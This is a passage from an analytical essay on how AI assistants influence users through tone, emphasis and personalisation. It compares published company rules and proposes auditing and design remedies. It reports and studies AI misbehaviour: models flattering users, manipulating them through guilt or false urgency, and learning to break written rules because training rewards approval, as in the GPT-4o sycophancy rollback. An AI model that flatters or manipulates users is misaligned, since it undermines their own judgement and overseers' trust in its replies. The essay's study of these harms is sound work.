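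The calculation about votes suggests a way to choose when neither option is better. An assistant could randomize the order of the candidates for each user, so that its effects on different users mostly cancel out instead of all favoring the same candidate. When Australian officials draw a single order by lot for everyone, one candidate gets the advantage. Tasmania varies the order between ballot papers, which spreads the advantage among the candidates. This works only for arbitrary choices, so it would be wrong to tell a random half of users that smoking is harmless.

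Finally, users can compare sources. Someone who doubts an assistant's account of a referendum can ask another assistant, read a newspaper or talk to a neighbour, and people who do this are harder to mislead. But people compare sources when they suspect something, and subrational influence rarely makes them suspicious. If different models have similar biases, a second one may also seem to confirm what the first one said.

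### The same good argument for everyone

Several of these worries apply to rational persuasion as well. Suppose an assistant gives ten million voters the same three considerations for a proposed tram line and the same three against it, all accurate and sourced. Small shifts in their opinions would still add up and might decide a referendum. If the assistant left out an important consideration, all ten million would miss it. The company running the assistant would still have the power to decide what counts as important, so domination would remain a problem even if the company used that power fairly.

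But pushing many people in the same direction can be good. When researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer, millions of people changed their minds because of the same fact, and that was a success. Influencing many people the same way is dangerous when the influence doesn't respond to evidence, because a mistake they share then goes uncorrected.

The other worries apply less to rational persuasion. Honest argument aims to reveal reasons, so by definition it is not emergent manipulation. Value collapse works by narrowing attention, which a balanced argument should widen. The worry about hypernudging still partly applies, because a system can select arguments for their predicted effect, just as it selects colours or times of day, even if every argument it selects is sound.

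Arguments are also easier to correct at scale. If a journalist finds a mistake in the assistant's figures for the tram line, one article can warn many of the ten million voters and show them what was wrong. If the assistant's tone of voice made the same voters slightly more favourable to the tram, there would be no statement to correct. Outsiders might detect the effect by running an experiment with tens of thousands of people, but only the company could run such experiments routinely.

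## What AI companies tell their models to do, and what rules they could adopt

Outsiders can rarely detect influence that works through tone or emphasis, so users depend heavily on the rules that AI companies set for their own models. Several companies now publish such rules, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that Microsoft joined them in September. Companies have no settled way to write these rules, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have had little independent guidance.

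### The published rules

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tells Claude to change people's beliefs only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. Claude may appeal to people's emotions if the appeal is "accurate and relevant". If it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should treat that as a warning sign. One reason for this caution is that Claude talks with so many people that it could influence society far more than any one person could.

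Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour more broadly than its developer intended. They worry that a model trained to recommend professional help even when this doesn't serve the person might learn to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. A ban on emotional language could similarly teach a model to respond to a frightened smoker with impersonal facts.

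But they also accept that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that such rules make sense where individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Influence through style seems to be such a case, because a single conversation doesn't show how a tone of voice affects 100 million people.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, the company said its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and should not steer them with an agenda. The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), keeps the rule against steering users towards the model's own agenda. Under this version, models also must not provide political persuasion tailored to a particular person or group, even when a user asks for it. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this restriction among the platform-level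 rules of early 2025, which users and developers could not override.

That refusal can be justified, even in a document that otherwise tries to give users as much freedom as possible, because the user who requests a tailored message is usually not the person it will influence. A campaign worker can't consent on a neighbour's behalf to a letter that plays on her fear of losing her house. OpenAI also has a "red line", a principle meant to hold wherever people use its models, against "targeted or scaled" manipulation and against eroding participation in civic life. A model can write ten million such letters, which could damage an election even though a single letter would do little.

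The rule allows users to request general political persuasion, such as an essay in favour of a tax cut. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, supplying facts changed opinions much more than personalisation did, so OpenAI restricts the less persuasive method. The restriction is still defensible, because a letter built around someone's private fears can wrong them even if a list of facts would have persuaded them more.

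OpenAI has since rewritten its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not adopt one because the user seems likely to want it.

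*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the red lines are unchanged and quotes a new passage on paternalism. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think again. It can raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

The same update removed most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style. Style should now adapt to what people prefer. This leaves a large gap, because when a chatbot's answers bypass people's deliberation, they do so mostly through wording, length and tone. An assistant that uses the tone each user likes may also be using the tone most likely to make them agree.

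Google DeepMind treats the problem as one of dangerous capabilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and in September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this would likely cause severe harm on a large scale. The company tests its models for this, and its trials with Gemini 3 Pro measured some of the relevant abilities. The framework covers when the company should add safeguards, but not how a model should speak to an individual user, such as a smoker.

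### Four replies to a smoker

No single reply to a smoker would reach Google DeepMind's threshold. Applying the other two companies' rules to the replies discussed at the start gives roughly these results:

| Reply | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid description of a diseased lung | Allowed if accurate and relevant | Allowed if it answers the smoker's question and serves no agenda of the model's own |
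| A reassuring frame | Allowed if it does not mislead | Probably allowed, unless it hides facts the smoker needs |
| An appeal to guilt about her children | Doubtful, but not clearly excluded | Doubtful, but not clearly excluded |
| A plan with Monday already filled in | Not directly addressed | Allowed as a suggestion, but not as a decision made for her |

The lung is the easiest case, although whether it counts as "relevant" depends on how the assistant presents it. A description of lungs after 40 years of smoking is accurate, but it has little bearing on the present health of a 22-year-old who started last summer. The assistant could make it relevant by saying that she would risk this damage if she kept smoking.

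A reassuring framing can mislead even when every statement in it is true. The assistant could truthfully tell an American smoker that her country has more former smokers than current ones, or that most attempts to quit fail. The first fact is more encouraging and might be the better one to start with if she has lost hope. But if she is deciding whether to use medication, she needs to know how often people fail without it. Both companies' rules would then seem to require the assistant to tell her the discouraging fact too, though they would let it come second.

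Whether Anthropic's rules allow an appeal to guilt can depend on a few words. If an AI tells a mother who smokes, "Your children will grow up without a mother," the prediction is false, so it fails Anthropic's requirement of accuracy. "Smoking makes it more likely that you will die while your children are young" is true, and it is relevant if she cares about them, though it may also make her feel terrible. Researchers at Google DeepMind counted appeals to guilt as manipulative cues, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI rules out an accurate one. The better objection to the second sentence is that she may not have raised the subject. If she asked only which treatment works best, she has not invited anyone to judge her as a parent.

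With the preselected plan, what the assistant can do matters as well as what it writes. The smoker can change the Monday date in a draft, but an assistant with access to her calendar and pharmacy account could book the date and order the patches. OpenAI's passage about predicted decisions applies well to the order, since an assistant that expects her to agree should still ask before placing it. The passage is less helpful with the draft, where the assistant has decided nothing for her but has made one date much more likely than the others.

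OpenAI promises to be open with ChatGPT users about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. It encourages outside developers who build on its models to do the same but does not require it, so the developer of a quit-smoking app could keep its persuasive strategy secret. Askell and colleagues likewise ask Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that use it, without requiring a justification. A smoker using such an app would then have to trust both its developer and the company that made the model, and may not know which company that is.

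### Choosing what to emphasise

Anthropic's rules let Claude choose what to stress, within limits. In one example, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that what is clear in hindsight was not clear at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared.

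If the reply's order and warmth ease the owner's guilt without the owner weighing them, the reply is subrational influence. It still seems right, because nothing in it is false, a friend would offer the same comfort, and Claude could openly explain why it began with hindsight. The emphasis also depends on the facts. If the owner had ignored a vet's warnings for six weeks, the remark about hindsight would be untrue, and Claude would have to say something else.

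If the owner has a second cat with the same early symptoms, though, the comforting reply might lead them to miss the illness again. Claude should still be gentle, but it must also tell the owner which signs to look for and advise a visit to the vet. Claude may leave facts in the background out of compassion only if the person does not need them to make a decision.

OpenAI's October 2025 rule is worded more strictly, since it treats selective emphasis as a way of steering people. But the rule concerns steering in pursuit of the model's own agenda. Comforting a grieving person is hardly an agenda in that sense, so the two companies would probably accept the same reply. They might disagree when the emphasis serves a goal that the model has and the user doesn't, such as getting a contented meat-eater to think about animal suffering. OpenAI would forbid choosing facts for that purpose. Anthropic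 would ask whether the appeal was accurate and relevant. It could well be both, but Anthropic's concern about Claude's effect on society would count against volunteering it.

### Disclosure as a rule for developers

The main weakness of Anthropic's version of the disclosure test is that it depends on whether the influencer would be comfortable disclosing the influence. A shameless salesman would pass because he would be comfortable admitting that he can cry on demand. A model might pass for equally bad reasons, since its developer's training shapes what it treats as acceptable.

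A developer could improve the test by having the assistant imagine explaining its choice of words to the user, and consider whether the user would object. Few smokers would mind being told "I described the lung because you told me statistics no longer mean anything to you", but many would mind "I mentioned your children because parents give in more easily".

Some good influence would stop working if the assistant disclosed it at the time. Someone having a panic attack may calm down because the assistant writes in short, slow sentences, and explaining the technique might bring the panic back. But the assistant could easily explain it an hour later, and the person would probably be grateful. The test should therefore be whether the assistant could explain its influence at some point, even if not at the time.

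Disclosure also doesn't excuse everything. A companion app could tell a user that it was about to make them feel guilty for leaving, and then do it. The app would have been honest, but it would still be pressuring the user to stay. As with pension defaults, telling people about the influence may not give them much more control over it.

The hardest cases are those where nobody knows what to disclose. A developer can't warn users about a slant that no one has looked for, and a model's explanation of its own wording may be wrong, just as people misjudge why they chose something. The test therefore catches only deliberate or at least visible influence when it is applied to one conversation at a time.

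Personalisation makes this worse. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's new guidance on memory tells the model to use stored information about a user silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation pleasant, since few people want to read "as you told me in March" in every answer. But a smoker might receive a reply built around her father's illness without realising that her remark from months ago had prompted it. The assistant could keep the natural wording and let her tap the reply to see which memories it had used.

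A developer can also apply the test to its own decisions. Each time it changes how a model speaks, it could write down what it rewarded in training and why, in a sentence fit for publication. "We kept the warmer tone because users understood the answers better" would pass. Most companies would be embarrassed to publish "We kept it because more people renewed their subscriptions," which would suggest a problem with the decision.

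### Other principles and their counterexamples

A principle of **reflective endorsement** permits any influence the person would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant facts. It explains why the wording that helps a depressed patient act on her own judgement may be acceptable. OpenAI's new passage uses a cautious form of the idea, in which the model considers what people might conclude on reflection but lets them reach their own conclusions.

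Influence can itself cause a person to endorse it. If an assistant spent a year convincing a user that making decisions is tiresome and that she should leave them to it, by the end she would sincerely approve of everything it had done. A developer might instead ask whether the person would have approved beforehand. But someone who has never cared for music cannot judge in advance whether to welcome a teacher who changes that, and few people would call the lessons manipulative. Endorsement is better evidence when the person still hears other views and could easily change their mind.

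**Evidence-responsiveness** requires that the influence would change if the facts did, which avoids the problem of manufactured approval. But a shopping assistant could meet this requirement by writing "only two left" whenever, and only when, a product is the best buy for that customer. The message would track the customer's interests perfectly but be a lie about the stock. So a developer also has to require that each cue be true to what it appears to convey. A statement about scarcity should depend on the actual stock, and an expression of confidence should depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

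**Equal treatment of opposing views** is easier to check. A developer can ask a model to argue for a tax cut and then for a tax rise, and compare the length, warmth and number of qualifications in the two answers. OpenAI's default of objectivity is a similar principle. Equal treatment fails where the evidence strongly supports one side, as it does on whether smoking is harmful. A model could also satisfy the principle by treating both sides equally badly, for example by frightening left-wing and right-wing users to the same degree.

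A rule of **no optimisation for uptake** would forbid developers from choosing wording because it makes people more likely to accept a claim or follow advice. Developers could still test versions of an answer and keep the one that more people understood. This rule fits the narrower argument from respect most closely.

The most awkward counterexample to a strict rule is a message about suicide. If a trial showed that one wording led more people in danger to phone a crisis line, it would be absurd to forbid the developer from using it. An exception could cover goals that the company announces publicly and that nearly all the people affected share, as long as every wording in the trial was honest. The requirement that nearly everyone share the goal would exclude political goals and most commercial ones. Quitting smoking might qualify for people who have asked for help with it, but probably not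 for someone who has only asked the price of a cigar.

Finally, **population-level auditing** would measure what a model does to its users' beliefs as a whole. It can find effects that no conversation reveals, but it requires enormous samples. Suppose an auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 percentage points in a view that half of users hold. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, each of the two groups needs about

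2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million people.

Only a company with very many users could do this, and it would repeat Facebook's mistake if it enrolled people without asking them.

Even a perfect audit would not show whether a shift in users' opinions was bad. If users became three points more favourable to nuclear power after an update, the new model might have supplied facts they had overlooked, or it might only have sounded more confident. To find out which, the company could give volunteers the same facts in several tones. If the volunteers' opinions varied with the tone, the company would have good reason to remove that effect.

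These principles also require action from different parties. A model can apply the disclosure test during a conversation, but it can't decide what its developer rewards in training or measure the combined effect of a billion other conversations. A rulebook addressed only to the model will therefore leave out the rules that prohibit optimising for uptake and require auditing, which only the company can follow.

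### Remedies in the design of the product

Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues argued in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that most safeguards deal with the outcomes of persuasion and neglect the process. They proposed identifying the mechanisms through which a model persuades people and choosing remedies that address them. One such remedy is a second model, prompted to recognise manipulation, that screens replies. Another is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get the model to manipulate someone. Applied to an assistant for smokers, their six mechanisms might suggest the following:

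| Mechanism | What the smoker might see | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Praise that makes the next piece of advice hard to refuse | Test whether praise makes users accept bad advice |
| Human-like behaviour | "I'd be so disappointed in you" | Train the model not to claim hurt feelings |
| Personalisation | An unprompted mention of her father's emphysema | Use personal details only for purposes she would expect |
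| Deception | An invented success rate | Check figures against a medical source |
| Manipulative strategies | False urgency about a "last chance" to quit | Screen replies for known tactics |
| Changes to the choices on offer | Monday highlighted and other dates hidden | Show several dates equally clearly |

This approach gives engineers something specific to fix. A filter for false urgency won't address hidden dates, and a company that installed only that filter might believe it had dealt with manipulation. Companies also have to keep the list up to date, because training can lead a model to tactics that nobody has named.

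In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Philipp Koralus proposes building agents that help people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did by questioning his companions instead of lecturing them. He thinks that without AI, people may be overwhelmed by complicated decisions, but with it they may hand control of their choices to whoever designs the options. He argues that nudging looked compatible with freedom when governments did a little of it, but threatens autonomy at the scale of AI.

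Such an agent might ask the smoker what went wrong last time, what she expects from a patch, and what would change her mind. It would then use her answers to shape the plan. This fits the argument from respect better than a ready-made recommendation does, and the agent may learn something it could not have guessed.

Questions also steer people, however. "What would your children say?" directs attention as firmly as any statement, and Socrates usually knew what conclusion he was leading people to. The counselling chatbot tested by Ali and colleagues asked questions designed to move smokers towards quitting. Koralus's agents would therefore need a rule about which questions to ask, and the candidate principles would apply to that rule too. People also sometimes just want an answer, such as the dose on a packet of patches, and they should get it.

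A more modest design would leave the reply unchanged but point out its persuasive tactics. An interface could underline a sentence and add a note such as "this appeals to guilt" or "this figure has no source". The research on repeated claims gives some reason to think this would help, since doubts attached to particular statements worked better than general warnings. Users could switch the notes off.

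But the notes would rely on a classifier, and the AI judge in Google DeepMind's trials often disagreed with ordinary people on harder examples. Missing labels might do more harm than wrong ones, because readers could assume an unmarked paragraph had been checked and approved. When the influence comes from leaving something out, there is also no text to underline. The design would probably work best on cruder tactics, such as invented deadlines, and would do little about emphasis and tone.

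### Why training on approval can defeat a written rule

A written rule affects users only if training makes the model follow it. Askell and colleagues say the constitution plays a crucial role in Claude's training, but admit that Claude may not always live up to it. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the document gives little information about how it is used in training. He adds that it leaves out hard questions, such as what happens when loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with the aim of building trust in what AI tells people.

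Developers commonly refine chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Suppose two answers contain the same facts, and people choose the more flattering one 60 percent of the time. The formula gives the more flattering answer a bonus of about 0.4 points. The chatbot gets this bonus every time it flatters, even though few of the raters would have said they were rewarding flattery.

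Now suppose the developer also has a written rule against flattery, and takes off 3 points whenever a checker catches a violation. If the checker catches one violation in ten, flattery loses 0.3 points on average and gains 0.4, so training will favour breaking the rule. To reverse this, the developer would have to catch more than about 13 percent of violations or raise the penalty. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can write a clear rule, mean it, and still train a model to break it.

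Human raters are especially likely to miss subrational influence when they grade a model's answers. This kind of influence needs a rule because people are poor at noticing it, and raters have the same weakness. If a confident tone makes them believe a false claim, they will mark the answer as accurate, and their approval will reward both the tone and the error.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users heavily. The company's Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the incident led the company to reveal more about how it evaluates its models.

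Training on human ratings can also give a model a political slant. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the company acknowledges that people tend to prefer responses that match their own politics. If most raters lean one way, the model may come to lean that way too. A model that can guess each user's views can earn even higher ratings by agreeing with everyone, which would break OpenAI's rule against guessing what people want to hear.

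Developers measure how well their models follow the rules. On OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* checked 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation.

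These are older models, and the averages cover everything from tone to dangerous instructions, so a model could score 90 percent while failing most of the items on manipulation. The tests also grade what a reply contains, so they could detect an appeal to guilt. They would miss a slightly warmer tone that made users slightly more agreeable, because each reply would look fine by itself.

Several changes to training would help. Before raters compare two answers, the developer could rewrite both in the same tone and at the same length, so that approval depended more on the content. It could ask raters to explain an answer back and reward the one they understood. Or it could ask the smoker three months later whether the advice had been useful, so that training no longer rewarded replies that felt good only briefly. But delayed ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a person whom the assistant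 has thoroughly won over may still rate it highly.

Companies still face commercial pressure to let their models flatter users, who often prefer it. On the day it published its new Model Spec, OpenAI also released an update to make GPT-6 less flattering. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the change applied to the free and cheapest plans but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, and the Plus and Pro version may have needed the correction less. Publishing how often each version flatters users would show whether it did.
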